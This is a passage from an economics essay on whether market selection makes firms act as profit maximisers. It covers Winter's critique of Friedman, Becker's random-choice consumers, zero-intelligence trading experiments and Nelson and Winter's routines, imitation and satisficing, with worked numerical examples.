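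Because x multiplies the whole expression, a rare type spreads slowly even if it is far better than the others. If the maximisers had started with 1 per cent of the capital instead of half, they would have needed about 146 periods to reach 90 per cent. A type that starts at zero stays at zero, as Blume and Easley observed about maximisers.

Imperfect persistence can help when no firm maximises at first. If each firm has a 1 per cent chance per period of tossing the coin, some will soon start to maximise by accident. Their share reaches half after about 52 periods and approaches the same 90 per cent as before. Tossing the coin can therefore create good habits as well as destroy them. An industry that starts with no maximisers will end up with more of them if its firms occasionally change their ways than if they never do, as long as the changes are rare enough for selection to keep up.

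### Winter's other conditions

Besides stable behaviour, Friedman's conclusion requires that profits lead to growth. In Winter's model, profitable firms reinvest their profits and expand, while firms with losses shrink. If the firms in the example instead paid all their profits to their owners, maximisers' share of the capital would stay at half, even if every firm kept its behaviour unchanged. Friedman's conclusion also requires that some firms follow the maximising rule from the start, or that something creates that rule later.

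Entry can also prevent maximisers from taking over. Tokumaru reports Winter's point that a less viable type of firm can dominate an industry if enough firms of that type keep entering it. The arithmetic is the same as for forgetful firms. Suppose existing firms never change their behaviour, but newcomers own a tenth of the capital at the start of each period. If half of the newcomers maximise, the maximisers' share again settles at 60 per cent. If none of them maximises, and they bring in more than about 4.5 per cent of the capital each period, they dilute the maximisers faster than the maximisers can grow, and the maximisers' share falls towards zero. An economist therefore needs to know how many firms enter, and how they behave when they arrive, to predict what selection will do.

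A further condition is that the growth of successful firms must not change input prices so much that their behaviour is no longer the best. Suppose that no workshop in the desk trade follows a maximising rule, but that some always charge 70, which happens to be the best price. They earn 80 a week, while workshops that always charge 80 earn 70, so the first group expands faster and buys more wood. If its purchases push the cost of wood and labour from 30 to 50 a desk, a workshop that charges 70 makes no profit, while one that charges 80 makes 10. In Tokumaru's account, Winter saw this as a reason to doubt that firms which happen to take the best action will stay ahead as they grow.

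Penrose had anticipated the difficulty. She argued that to predict which firms will survive, an economist would have to trace all the reactions a change in conditions sets off, and that economists know far too little to do so. Tokumaru believes her criticism strongly influenced Winter's model. Nelson and Winter later built a model in which the as-if hypothesis does describe firms in the long run, but its assumptions remove the problem. Blume and Easley point out that the model has fixed prices and gives all firms access to the same technology, so one kind of firm is the fittest throughout.

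Winter also described the end point of selection, a "selection equilibrium" in which every remaining firm earns zero profit, so none grows or shrinks. In the case that Tokumaru illustrates, three rules survive, and only one is the maximising rule. The other two lead to the same action as the maximising rule at the equilibrium price, so selection does not remove them. A large change in conditions could make these two rules lead to worse actions, but the new conditions would have to last long enough for the firms using them to shrink away. Winter thought this quite uncertain.

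Friedman's conclusion is still possible. Winter (2008), in *Competition and Selection*, describes the claim that a firm must maximise profit to survive as an informal summary of what a class of theorems establishes. He valued these theorems for making explicit the strong assumptions they need.

### How far the objection reaches

Winter's objection defeats only one of two readings of Friedman's phrase "random chance". If chance acts anew each period, as in the coin-tossing industry, growth does not spread maximisation. If chance acts only once, when the founder picks a way of doing business, and the firm keeps to it, the share of maximisers grows just as it would if they had all chosen deliberately. Alchian's travellers, who keep to their roads, fit this second reading. "Habitual reaction", the other cause Friedman named, easily meets Winter's requirement that behaviour persist.

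A defender of Friedman could therefore say that Winter attacked an unimportant case, because firms plainly do have habits. Evidence from the marginalist controversy supports this reply. The businessmen who told Hall and Hitch that they priced at full cost were describing stable rules. Critics had offered such rules as proof that firms do not maximise, but an argument from selection works only if firms behave in much the same way from one year to the next.

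However, this reply restricts Friedman's claim that the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour could be "anything at all". If the cause has to last, an economist who relies on selection needs to know how firms make decisions and how often they change their methods. The selection argument was supposed to make such facts about the inside of the firm irrelevant. Winter complains that mainstream economists still treat everything about firms' internal processes as detail they can ignore.

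A firm can also keep the same rule and stop maximising profit. When the rent rises, the workshop with the 40 per cent markup keeps applying its rule but no longer charges the profit-maximising price. In the Price equation this counts as a failure of transmission, because z has gone from 1 to 0. Habits that preserve an action or a simple formula will preserve maximisation only while conditions stay much the same. To keep maximising as conditions change, a firm would need a rule that gives the right response to each of them, and such a rule is harder to find by accident.

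Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, examined Winter's conditions in the light of later evolutionary theory and then asked what maximising behaviour means in an evolutionary setting, which he considered neither obvious nor straightforward. The workshop with the fixed markup, for example, charges the profit-maximising price in a year of low rent but never follows a maximising rule. The share of maximisers in an industry, and so any calculation of what selection has achieved, depends on whether one judges firms by their prices or by their rules.

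Friedman's main defence of the hypothesis was its record of successful prediction. Winter's objection does not challenge that record, but it removes the independent reason that selection seemed to give for expecting the record to continue. Winter answers Friedman's broader defence by distinguishing a theory from an engineering approximation. Friedman had noted that bodies often fall as if they were in a vacuum. Winter replies that an approximation that works well in one context may still be a poor general theory, and that a good theory of the firm would help economists see when profit maximisation is a reasonable working assumption. By that standard, the argument from selection should include an estimate of how long firms' habits last, which Friedman did not offer.

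## What survival and budget limits achieve with no inheritance

Winter's desk maker, who draws his price from a hat every January, shows that growth cannot spread a behaviour that does not last. But some of the results economists expect from maximisers do not require behaviour to last, and a limit on what people can afford may be enough to produce them.

### Shoppers who choose at random

Gary Becker, who had studied under Friedman, made this argument about consumers in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). The standard theory assumes that consumers maximise utility, meaning that they choose the option they rank highest among those they can afford. Becker asked what would happen if they didn't choose this way.

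Suppose a shopper has $100 a week to spend on bread and cheese, which each cost $1 a unit. He spends it all but splits it between the two at random, with every split equally likely. He may buy anything from 0 to 100 units of bread, so a large group of these shoppers will buy an average of 50 each. If the price of bread rises to $2, nobody can buy more than 50 units, and the average falls to 25. The average is income divided by twice the price, so the group's demand curve slopes downwards even though no shopper considers the price.

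This holds for the crowd and not for each person in it. If everyone draws afresh after the price rise, one shopper in four will buy more bread than before. In a crowd of a thousand these oddities average out almost completely. Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", in a passage quoted by Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*

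Bread purchases fall partly because the higher price makes the shoppers poorer. To remove this effect, Becker supposed that their income rises to 150, which is enough to buy the old average basket of 50 units of each good at the new prices. The shoppers then buy 37.5 units of bread on average, still less than the original 50.

Becker also considered the opposite kind of consumer, who keeps buying what he bought before whenever he can. With an income of 150, a shopper used to 30 units of bread and 70 of cheese can carry on as before, but one used to 80 units of bread must buy less, because 75 is now the most anyone can buy. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) explains that habit therefore also lowers average purchases of bread.

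None of this makes the shoppers utility maximisers. Becker's impulsive shopper often does things like buying 30 of bread and 70 of cheese one week and the reverse the next, at the same prices. Someone with a stable ranking of baskets would do that only if he liked the two equally. Yet Peck (2006) shows that the average purchases of random choosers match those of a single consumer who maximises a Cobb-Douglas utility function, a textbook form under which a consumer spends a fixed share of his income on each good. An economist who saw only the totals could therefore fit that function perfectly, even though it would not describe any shopper's tastes.

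Whether shoppers maximise or choose at random matters for judging how well the market serves them. If half the shoppers like only bread and the other half only cheese, maximising bread lovers would each buy 100 units of bread at a price of 1 and 50 at a price of 2. The average across all shoppers would be 50 and then 25, the same as under random choice. But the random shoppers spend, on average, half their money on food they do not want. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer conclude more generally that an economist who gives up the assumption of rationality can still claim that markets are orderly, but not that they are optimal.

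A downward-sloping demand curve is therefore poor evidence of maximisation. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used Becker's random choice as an alternative explanation of how people buy.

The same arithmetic applies to firms with fixed budgets. If a factory spends 500 a week on workers and machines and divides the money at random afresh each time, it hires 2.5 workers on average at a wage of 100 and about 2.3 at a wage of 110. Alchian reached a similar prediction through bankruptcies among factories that never changed their methods, but in this example every factory changes its methods weekly and none closes.

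### Kirzner's question about prices

Israel Kirzner replied to Becker within months. He belonged to the Austrian school of economics, which studies markets as a process in which people discover and correct mistakes. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, he accepted that impulsive or habitual consumers would respond to a change in price as Becker described. But he objected that Becker had not explained how prices come about. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, ties this objection to Becker's having kept the assumption that consumers take prices as given.

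Suppose that a thousand of Becker's random shoppers face a bread price of 1 and so try to buy 50,000 units, but the bakers have baked only 40,000. Somebody would have to raise the price to 1.25 to bring purchases down to 40,000. A shopper who had set out to get bread and went home without it might offer more next time, but Becker's shoppers had no plan that could fail. Kirzner thought that prices move towards the right level because purposeful people revise plans that fail. He remarked that if molecules acted purposefully, no physicist would dare to ignore it (quoted in Liberty Matters' *Austrian versus Chicago Formalism*, 2018). Alchian had made the opposite point in his remark about atoms.

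Becker published a short reply in February 1963, and Kirzner a rejoinder. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer report that Becker's reply did not acknowledge the problem about prices. They suspect that Becker, like many economists, was tacitly relying on a "Walrasian auctioneer", an imaginary official who calls out prices until supply equals demand. In their 2009 introduction to Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet describe Kirzner's criticism more broadly, saying that Becker had assumed people with objectives after all. That goes too far, because Becker's arithmetic works for shoppers who have no objectives. Kirzner's narrower complaint about prices is sound, because Becker's result applies only once a price has changed.

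### Traders with "zero intelligence"

Thirty years later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let random traders set the prices. They were inspired by Becker and by Vernon Smith, who had found in 1962 that small groups trading in a laboratory quickly reached the price at which supply equals demand.

Gode and Sunder used a double auction. Each buyer has a private value for each unit, which is what it is worth to him, and each seller has a private cost. Buyers may post bids and sellers may post asking prices at any time. A trade takes place when the highest bid equals or exceeds the lowest asking price.

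In some of their markets the traders were people, and in others they were programs that picked prices at random. One type of program could name any price in a fixed range, however large the loss. The other could not bid above its value for the good or ask for less than its cost.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. In Tubaro's example, buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five at costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The gains are greatest when three units are traded, with the highest buyer values and the lowest seller costs, which yields 24 − 9 = 15. If all five units are traded, the gains are only 30 − 25 = 5, an efficiency of 33 per cent. Prices do not affect these totals, because a higher price only moves money from a buyer to a seller.

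*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies, in per cent, for the five markets that Gode and Sunder designed.

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, losses banned | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

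The random programs did about as well as people in four markets and better in the fifth when they were banned from making losses. Gode and Sunder concluded that the effect of human motivation and thought was of "second-order magnitude at best".

The auction's rules contribute to this as well as the ban. Under the ban alone, all five units in Tubaro's example could change hands if the buyer at 10 met the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 met the seller at 7, and so on. The auction makes this unlikely because the highest bid takes priority. Buyers with high values can draw higher bids, so they tend to trade early, and so do low-cost sellers. As these traders finish, the range of prices at which the rest can trade without loss narrows, and the last trades of the day tend to take place near the equilibrium price. The process starts again the next day, and the random traders do not improve.

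### What the random traders still had

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat show that Gode and Sunder's ban on losses describes how traders behave, in that they refuse trades that would leave them worse off. Gode and Sunder had described the ban as a budget constraint that the market imposes. But a buyer who values a desk at 70 and has 100 to spend can afford to bid 90. The organisers of a market have no reason to stop her, and they could not do so without knowing what the desk is worth to her. Tubaro agrees, but stresses that refusing losses is much less than maximising. She also points out that the traders had to buy their most valued unit first and sell their cheapest first, which takes some consistency.

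In the kind of selection Alchian described, a market can remove traders after they make losses, since a trader who keeps overpaying eventually runs out of money. In Gode and Sunder's experiment, however, the constrained programs never make a losing trade, so the experiment starts with the behaviour that such selection would eventually produce. The programs keep drawing new prices, but the rule against trading at a loss applies for as long as the market runs. The table shows how much the results depend on this rule.

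The results also depend on the rule that each trade cancelled all other offers, so a seller who had asked far too high a price soon drew another. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes these extra draws and finds that avoiding losses is not enough for efficiency without them. Learning slightly lowered efficiency when traders could redraw but raised it sharply when they could not.

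The case was weaker on prices from the start. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the average price among random traders is close to equilibrium only if the supply and demand curves are about equally steep, and can otherwise be far from it. Suppose ten sellers can each make one desk at a cost of 50, and five buyers each value a desk at 100. Competition among the sellers should bring the price down to 50. But random traders who refuse losses never trade below 50, so no low prices offset the high ones, and the average must be above 50. Efficiency is still 100 per cent if all five buyers get a desk.

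Even when random traders produce the right average price, their individual prices vary widely. Gjerstad and Shachat measured the standard deviation of prices within a trading period. The median was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that used past offers and trades to estimate which prices others would accept. Cliff and Bruten designed traders that raise or lower their profit margin in response to market events. In some cases this cut profit dispersion, the typical gap between what traders earn and what they would earn in equilibrium, to about a tenth of its level among random traders.

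Both improvements come from memory, which is a simple form of inheritance within one trader. Gode and Sunder's experiment answers only part of Kirzner's objection, although Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer thought it answered all of it. Random traders can produce prices without an auctioneer and exhaust most of the gains from trade, but they do not produce the steady prices that Smith observed. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) himself distinguishes market outcomes that are robust to traders' intelligence from others that are sensitive to it.

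Profit dispersion matters particularly for the selection argument because a firm finances its growth from its own profit, not from the market's total gains. If random prices determine how much each firm earns, profits may go to the wrong firms even in an efficient market.

### The best of a thousand firms

Selection by survival works only if firms keep behaving the same way, as Alchian's travellers did and Becker's shoppers did not need to. Even then, it can do no better than preserve the best behaviour already present among the firms. How good that behaviour is depends on how many firms there are and how hard the best possible behaviour is to find.

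Suppose a firm's profit depends on ten yes-or-no practices, such as whether it keeps spare stock or pays by the piece. Each practice has a right answer that adds to profit, and every firm decides each one by tossing a coin. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so among 1,000 firms about one, on average, will get all ten right, though there is a 38 per cent chance that none will. If one firm does and competition removes all the others, the survivor maximises profit without having tried to.

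With twenty practices there are more than a million combinations, and the expected number of firms with all twenty right among 1,000 is about 0.001. The best firm will most likely have 17 right. That is far better than the average of ten, but further competition among the same firms will not produce a better one. The same limit applies to any one-off filter, including one that picks the best of several answers from an AI model.

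Without inheritance, the entry of new firms helps only slowly. If 1,000 new firms entered each year, each choosing the right or wrong version of twenty practices by coin toss, and the best firm so far always survived, a firm with all twenty right would take about a thousand years to appear on average. With thirty practices, it would take about a million years.

Suppose instead that the newcomers copy the best firm and each changes one practice at random. The best firm has 17 practices right and three wrong, so about 150 of 1,000 newcomers will correct a mistake and reach 18. In the next round the newcomers copy one of these, and about 100 reach 19. In the round after that, about 50 reach 20. Copying gets there in three rounds, while independent entry would take a thousand years. Even if only one newcomer at a time copied the best firm, and others copied it only when it did better, it would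 take about 37 newcomers on average to get from 17 to 20.

Copying is so much faster because it keeps the answers already found. A newcomer who chooses twenty practices by coin toss has to get them all right at once, whereas an imitator has to get only one more right to improve on what it copied. Each additional practice doubles the number of possible combinations but adds at most one correction.

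Dave Cliff later applied this method to the traders he had designed with Bruten. He had tuned by hand the eight numerical settings that determined their behaviour, such as how fast they adjusted their margins. He replaced the hand-tuning with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly selects the better performers, recombines their settings and makes small random changes.

Copying is fast only if partial success is profitable. If the twenty practices worked like the digits of a combination lock, so that a firm with 19 right earned no more than a firm with ten, nobody could tell which firm to copy, and imitators would search as blindly as the coin-tossers. Alchian's grasshopper is an intermediate case, because it must sometimes move down before it can climb higher.

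The best behaviour must also stay the best while others copy it. In a 1990 double-auction tournament, thirty programs competed for prizes proportional to their profits. The winner, submitted by Todd Kaplan, waited while others bargained and entered the bidding when the bid and the asking price were close. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* recounts that the economist John Rust and his colleagues then let the more profitable programs become more numerous. Kaplan's program did well when the programs were equally common, but market efficiency fell once it was in the majority, because most traders were then waiting for others to bargain.

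## Routines, search and imitation as forms of inheritance

The imitators in the twenty-practice example could see exactly what the best firm did and copy it without error. Real firms often cannot do this even with their own practices, because no one in a firm knows everything it does. How far success carries forward depends on where a firm's behaviour is stored and how well it survives when staff leave, the firm opens more plants or rivals try to copy it.

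### What a routine preserves

In the best-known account, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) treated the routine as the firm's counterpart of a gene. A routine is a regular pattern of behaviour in an organisation, such as the way a factory assembles a product or a shop reorders stock. Nelson and Winter modelled routines on individual skill. Much of a skilled person's knowledge is tacit, which means he can use it but cannot fully put it into words. Their example, from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is a swimmer who stays afloat by never quite emptying his lungs, usually without knowing it.

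A factory's knowledge is even harder to write down, because it is spread over many people. Each worker knows his own job and the signals that call for it. A crane operator knows the hand signal for "down a little more", but this is useless unless somebody on the ground knows when to give it. Manuals and files help, but Nelson and Winter thought that organisations mostly "remember by doing", so a skill that people use for a few days every year or two gets rusty. Practice drills can keep it up, but they are expensive.

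The workshop that cuts its price when demand is weak could lose its rule in this way. After ten years of strong demand, the people who knew when to cut the price may have left or forgotten.

Routines also last because they settle conflicts. In an office with official hours of nine to five, everyone may know that little gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. The manager tolerates this, the staff do the usual amount of work, and neither side asks for more. Nelson and Winter called such an arrangement a truce. Proposing a sensible change may look like an attack on a colleague's position, so the firm may reject changes that an outsider would find obvious and easy. Truces therefore give a firm's behaviour the persistence that Winter had asked for in 1964, but they can protect wasteful habits as well as profitable ones.

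Routines can still change without anyone intending it. If the only employee who knows the important customers leaves, his successor has to work out the job from the remaining clues, while colleagues try to reshape it to suit themselves. Nelson and Winter called the result a mutation, and thought such undirected changes would usually do harm because the parts of an organisation depend on each other. Gradual changes are harder to notice. A firm whose wages fall behind the market may lose its better workers so slowly that nobody connects the falling quality of its product with wages.

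Friedman's successful firm acquires resources with which to grow, but growth spreads its behaviour only if the new plant works like the old one. Managers can use the old plant as a template, going back to see how it handles a problem, and a few experienced people sent to the new plant can teach the rest. However, some workers are bad at teaching, and others don't want to reveal how easy their jobs are. In Hungary, Polanyi watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs fail for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working in Germany.

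Nelson and Winter assumed faultless replication of routines in their formal models as a simplification. They drew largely on everyday observation and other scholars' work on organisations, and did not measure how faithfully routines persist. This is a serious gap, since the share that maximisers eventually reach depends heavily on persistence. They also warned that their account applies best to organisations that provide much the same goods or services for long periods, and does not neatly fit research laboratories and consulting firms.

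### Keeping what works and replacing what fails

Firms sometimes change their rules deliberately. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, built on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which a firm keeps its current rule while results are good enough and searches for another when they are not. Such a firm tends to keep rules that work and drop those that fail. It can improve without copying other firms, because over time it tries the rules that a varied population would try all at once.

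In the industry where maximisers earn 10 per cent and other firms earn 5, suppose that maximisers start with half of the capital and are satisfied, so they keep their behaviour. Each of the other firms has a 10 per cent chance per period of tossing a coin to decide whether to maximise. Maximisers then reach nine tenths of the capital in 19 periods, compared with 48 when no firm ever changes. If every firm paid out all its profits, so that none grew, switching alone would bring maximisers to that share in 32 periods. In the Price equation, transmission now adds to the maximisers' share instead of reducing it.

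This calculation assumes that firms are dissatisfied with 5 per cent and satisfied with 10. The outcome depends heavily on what firms consider good enough. Suppose that demand for desks is always strong, that workshops start evenly divided among the five prices from 60 to 100, and that an owner whose profit is below his target picks one of the five at random for the next week.

| Lowest weekly profit the owner accepts | Prices that owners keep | Share charging 70 in the long run |
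|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 25% |
| 50 | 60, 70, 80 | 33% |
| 75 | 70 | 100% |
| 85 | none | 20% |

Satisficing produces maximisation only if the target is above the second-best profit and no higher than the best, which is 80. An owner who knew enough to set such a target would have little need to search. Owners with a low target settle for mediocre prices, while those with a target above 80 keep drawing from the hat for ever, even after finding the best price.

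*Satisficing Equilibrium (2024)* reaches a related result for games, where each player's best action depends on what the others do. Its players change their action only when it is not one of their few best. In all but a tiny fraction of games with many players, this process settles down with everyone playing one of their few best actions, but not necessarily the best one.

In Winter's theorem, competition raises the standard that a firm's rule must meet to survive. In outline, firms in a competitive industry use rules from a limited set, and they expand when they make profits and contract when they make losses. A firm keeps its rule as long as it covers its costs. Otherwise it searches for another, and every rule has some chance of being found. If some firms also keep trying new rules while they are covering their costs, the industry eventually reaches the textbook competitive equilibrium.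 The surviving firms then earn only the normal return and, at the equilibrium price, act as maximisers would.

The firms that keep trying new rules are the "innovating remnant" of Winter's title. Without them, the desk trade could remain indefinitely with every workshop charging 60 or 80, because once the rent has risen to 150 they all break even and nobody searches. If one owner tries 70 anyway, he makes 10 a week and can expand. He and those who later discover the same price bid the rent up to 160. Workshops that charge 60 or 80 then lose 10 a week, and their owners have to search until they find 70 or a price close to it.

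It is less clear why anyone would experiment. At a rent of 150, an owner who picked one of the five prices at random would lose 20 a week on average, and the gain from finding the right one disappears once the rent reaches 160. Nelson and Winter suggested an answer by arguing that innovation can itself be a routine. A firm that always spends 4 per cent of its sales on research has a lasting habit of searching, although nobody can predict what it will find. On this view the remnant survives by habit as well as calculation, though firms whose research never pays will tend to shrink, as other unprofitable firms do.

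Stoelhorst (2008), in *Generalized Darwinism From the Bottom Up*, objects that explaining changes in routines by other routines leads to an infinite regress and leaves out the employees. He writes that only the people in a firm act, not the firm itself, and proposes to study how the hierarchy and social networks, among other things, select behaviour inside the firm. This adds a difficulty for the maximisation argument, because if managers promote people who avoid mistakes, employees may learn not to experiment even where the firm would profit from it.

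Failing firms may also search badly. Nelson and Winter pointed out that a firm in trouble may stick to its old ways, hoping that conditions will improve, and that the truce among its members tends to break down just when they most need to cooperate. Winter's theorem holds even when firms search badly, because it sets no limit on how long the industry will take. But an owner who chose all twenty practices by tossing coins would probably run out of money before getting them all right.

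### Copying a rival

A firm that copies a rival usually has no template to consult. Nelson and Winter considered an imitator who gets no help and cannot look inside the rival's plant. If the rival's product is a new combination of standard parts, the imitator may learn all he needs by taking one apart, and sometimes a rumour is enough. If the product depends on tacit skills built up over years, even the rival might fail to repeat its success in a second plant. Most cases lie between these extremes. The imitator hires away some of the rival's employees, collects what clues he can and solves the remaining problems himself, helped by knowing that a solution exists.

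Actions are often easier to observe than rules. A desk maker can see that a prosperous rival charges 70. While demand is strong, he cannot tell whether the rival always charges 70, adds 40 per cent to average cost or cuts the price to 60 in weak years, because all three rules produce the same price. If he copies only the price, he may keep charging 70 after demand has weakened and the rival has moved to 60. Imitation can therefore spread a profitable action through an industry without spreading the rule that made it profitable.

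Alchian had noticed that copying errors are a source of novelty. Nelson and Winter remarked that an imitator with very few clues "might as well adopt the more prestigious title" of innovator. An imitator who wants to make money has no reason to correct an error that turns out to be profitable. But errors are useful only if they are fairly rare. Suppose a newcomer copies a firm that has 17 of the twenty practices right, and the newcomer has a 5 per cent chance of reversing each practice by mistake. The average copy has about 16 right, and 6 copies in 100 are better than the original. If the chance of an error rises to 20 per cent, the average copy has about 14 right and only 2 in 100 are better.

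Imitators may also copy firms that were merely lucky. Suppose 100 workshops make plain desks and each earns 10 a year. Another 100 gamble on new fashions, and each has a one-in-five chance of earning 40 in any year and otherwise earns nothing. Gambling is the worse policy because it earns an average of 8 a year. Yet in a typical year about 20 gamblers earn 40, more than any desk maker, so a newcomer who copies the most profitable workshop will almost certainly take up gambling.

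A longer record helps a newcomer little if he still looks for the most successful firm. With 100 gamblers, it would take nearly four centuries before the luckiest was more likely than not to have averaged less than 10 a year. Comparing the two groups' average earnings works much better. The plain-desk makers earn more on average than the gamblers in about 87 per cent of years, so he would usually choose correctly after a single year. But he would have to see the failures as well as the successes, and know which policy each workshop followed.

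Models of imitation often give firms better information than this. In *Evolving Rules (2025)*, firms choose how much to produce, and a firm that revises its rule may switch to one used by the firms with the highest average profits. The copied object is the rule itself, which a real rival could seldom see. (When there are only a few sellers, copying the most profitable one can also lead them away from maximum profit, because each firm's output affects the others' earnings.)

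Imitation introduces errors, but unlike growth, it can spread a good practice without the firm that invented it taking over the industry. In Nelson and Winter's simulations, industries tended to become less concentrated when firms directed their search towards imitating others than when they tried to innovate. Measuring inheritance only by the growth of successful firms would miss the spread of practices through copying.

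### Are firms a Darwinian population?

Nelson and Winter's comparison of routines with genes led to a dispute about whether firms have inheritance in the biological sense. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, argued that habits and routines really are replicators and that the firm is their interactor, so the fate of the routines inside a firm depends on how the firm fares in its environment.

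Hodgson and Knudsen define a habit as an acquired disposition to behave in a certain way in certain situations, which may go unused for a long time. People copy habits indirectly, through behaviour. One person acts on a habit, another repeats the behaviour, and the repetition gives the second person a similar habit. Their brains need not be alike in any other respect. Because the copying is indirect, the second person can also pick up things that were not part of the first person's habit. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that this allows the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which the nineteenth-century naturalist Lamarck believed in and which biologists generally reject for organisms.

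They apply four criteria from the anthropologist Robert Aunger to show that this is replication. The source must help cause the copy, the copy must resemble the source, the information that makes them alike must come from the source, and one thing must become two. An apprentice who picks up his master's way of cutting joints meets all four. A workshop that charges 70 year after year fails the last because there is still only one workshop with one habit. Aunger's standard is therefore stricter than Winter's objection to Friedman requires.

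The philosophers Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz took the opposite side in 2009, criticising organisational ecology, the research programme Michael Hannan and John Freeman began in the 1970s. Hannan and Freeman held that organisations change little after their founding, and explained the variety of organisations mainly by which kinds are founded and which kinds fail. Dollimore (2013) sets out Reydon and Scholz's objections in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*. Organisational ecologists define a population by the form its members share. A firm with an entirely new form therefore falls outside the population, so the population can grow or shrink but cannot evolve into something new. Biologists instead define a population as organisms connected by reproduction, common descent and other interactions. Reydon and Scholz concluded that populations of organisations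 lack what they would need to take part in evolution.

Dollimore agrees that the definition by shared form is a mistake and that organisational ecology has no account of inheritance, but she thinks this lack makes it incomplete rather than un-Darwinian. She proposes adding replicators and interactors so that the theory can explain how knowledge is passed on. Reydon and Scholz (2013), in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, replied that this does not solve the main problem and that the programme is deeply incompatible with Darwinian thinking. Dollimore then accused them of insisting on direct analogies with biology when only the core principles have to apply.

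Her position is stronger for routines than for firms. One could in principle establish a line of descent for a pricing formula by tracing the managers who carried it from one company to the next, even though the companies have no common ancestor. But this works only if the formula came from the earlier company. Where imitators had few clues and solved most of the problem themselves, similar routines are weak evidence of descent, and Reydon and Scholz's doubts still apply.

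Some philosophers defend Nelson and Winter's models as evolutionary without looking for replicators. They grant that the firms do not reproduce in any usual sense, that firms search with a purpose whereas genes mutate blindly, and that nothing in the models corresponds to the difference between an organism and its genes. But they regard such reproduction, blind mutation and the organism-gene distinction as peculiarities of biology that a general theory of evolution can do without. This defence widens the definition of evolution to include the models, so it cannot by itself show that their firms will come to maximise profit.

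### What the maximisation argument needs

Friedman's conclusion does not depend on whether market selection counts as Darwinian. If firms reinvest their profits and never change their habits, and no firm enters, copies another or has offspring, maximisers still take over the industry. Reydon and Scholz could reasonably refuse to call this process Darwinian. But the maximisers would lose their advantage if their habits did not carry over to the new plants their profits paid for.

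Satisficing firms can also do without growth if they can tell a good result from a poor one and remember what they did to get it. This is still hard when results depend on luck. The plain-desk maker who sees his neighbour earn 40 may decide 10 is no longer good enough and give up the better policy.

If no firm maximises to begin with, firms have to find the maximising rule before selection can favour it. They can find a simple rule, such as charging a price of 70, by blind search, but to find a complicated one they have to build on partial successes. Firms can do this without having offspring, either by copying rivals' partial successes or by keeping their own and changing a few details at a time.

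## Growth from retained earnings and when it favours maximisers

If every firm keeps its decision rule permanently and grows only out of retained earnings (the profit it reinvests), inheritance is perfect by assumption, and Winter's objection about coin-tossing firms no longer applies. In the earlier calculation with returns of 10 and 5 per cent, the maximisers gradually acquire all the capital. But that calculation took the two returns as given, whereas in a market a firm's return depends on the price of its product, which depends on how much the other firms produce.

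### Rules that match the maximiser only in equilibrium

Nelson and Winter included a model of this kind in their 1982 book, although most of the book concerns industries out of equilibrium. Each firm has a production method, which determines its cost per unit, and a capacity rule, which determines how much of its equipment it runs at each price. Input prices never change, so the same method is cheapest whatever the product sells for. The product's price falls as the industry's output rises. As in Winter's 1964 model, profitable firms expand and loss-making firms shrink until the industry stops changing, a state Nelson and Winter called a static selection equilibrium.

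Suppose a machine in a flour mill can grind one tonne a week. The cheapest method costs 6 a tonne for grain and labour, and the machine costs 4 a week, including a normal return on the money invested in it. If flour sells for 11, mills that use the cheapest method and run all their machines make 1 a week per machine and buy more machines, and their extra output lowers the price. If flour sells for 9, they lose 1 a week per machine and stop replacing machines that wear out, so output falls and the price rises. The price therefore settles at 10, the lowest unit cost plus the cost of capital. At that price, a mill whose method costs 7 a tonne loses 1 a week per machine and eventually disappears.

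A mill with the cheapest method also has to run at full capacity to survive at a price of 10, but several different rules can lead it to do so. Nelson and Winter called a capacity rule "eligible" if it leads to full use of capacity at the equilibrium price. The maximising rule is to run every machine whenever flour sells for more than 6, because each machine costs 4 a week even when idle. Full-cost pricing, under which a mill refuses to sell for less than 10, is also eligible, and so is running the machines whatever the price. The table gives the weekly profit per machine under these three rules and one ineligible rule.

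| Rule for using capacity | Price 10 | Price 8 | Price 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run whenever the price is above 6 (maximising) | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Sell only at 10 or more (full cost) | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Always run | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Run half the machines unless the price reaches 12 | −2 | −3 | −4.5 |

As long as flour sells for 10, mills using any of the three eligible rules break even, and each rule keeps the share of the industry it had when the price settled. Only the mills that run half their machines disappear. This is an example of Winter's 1964 observation that several rules can survive together.

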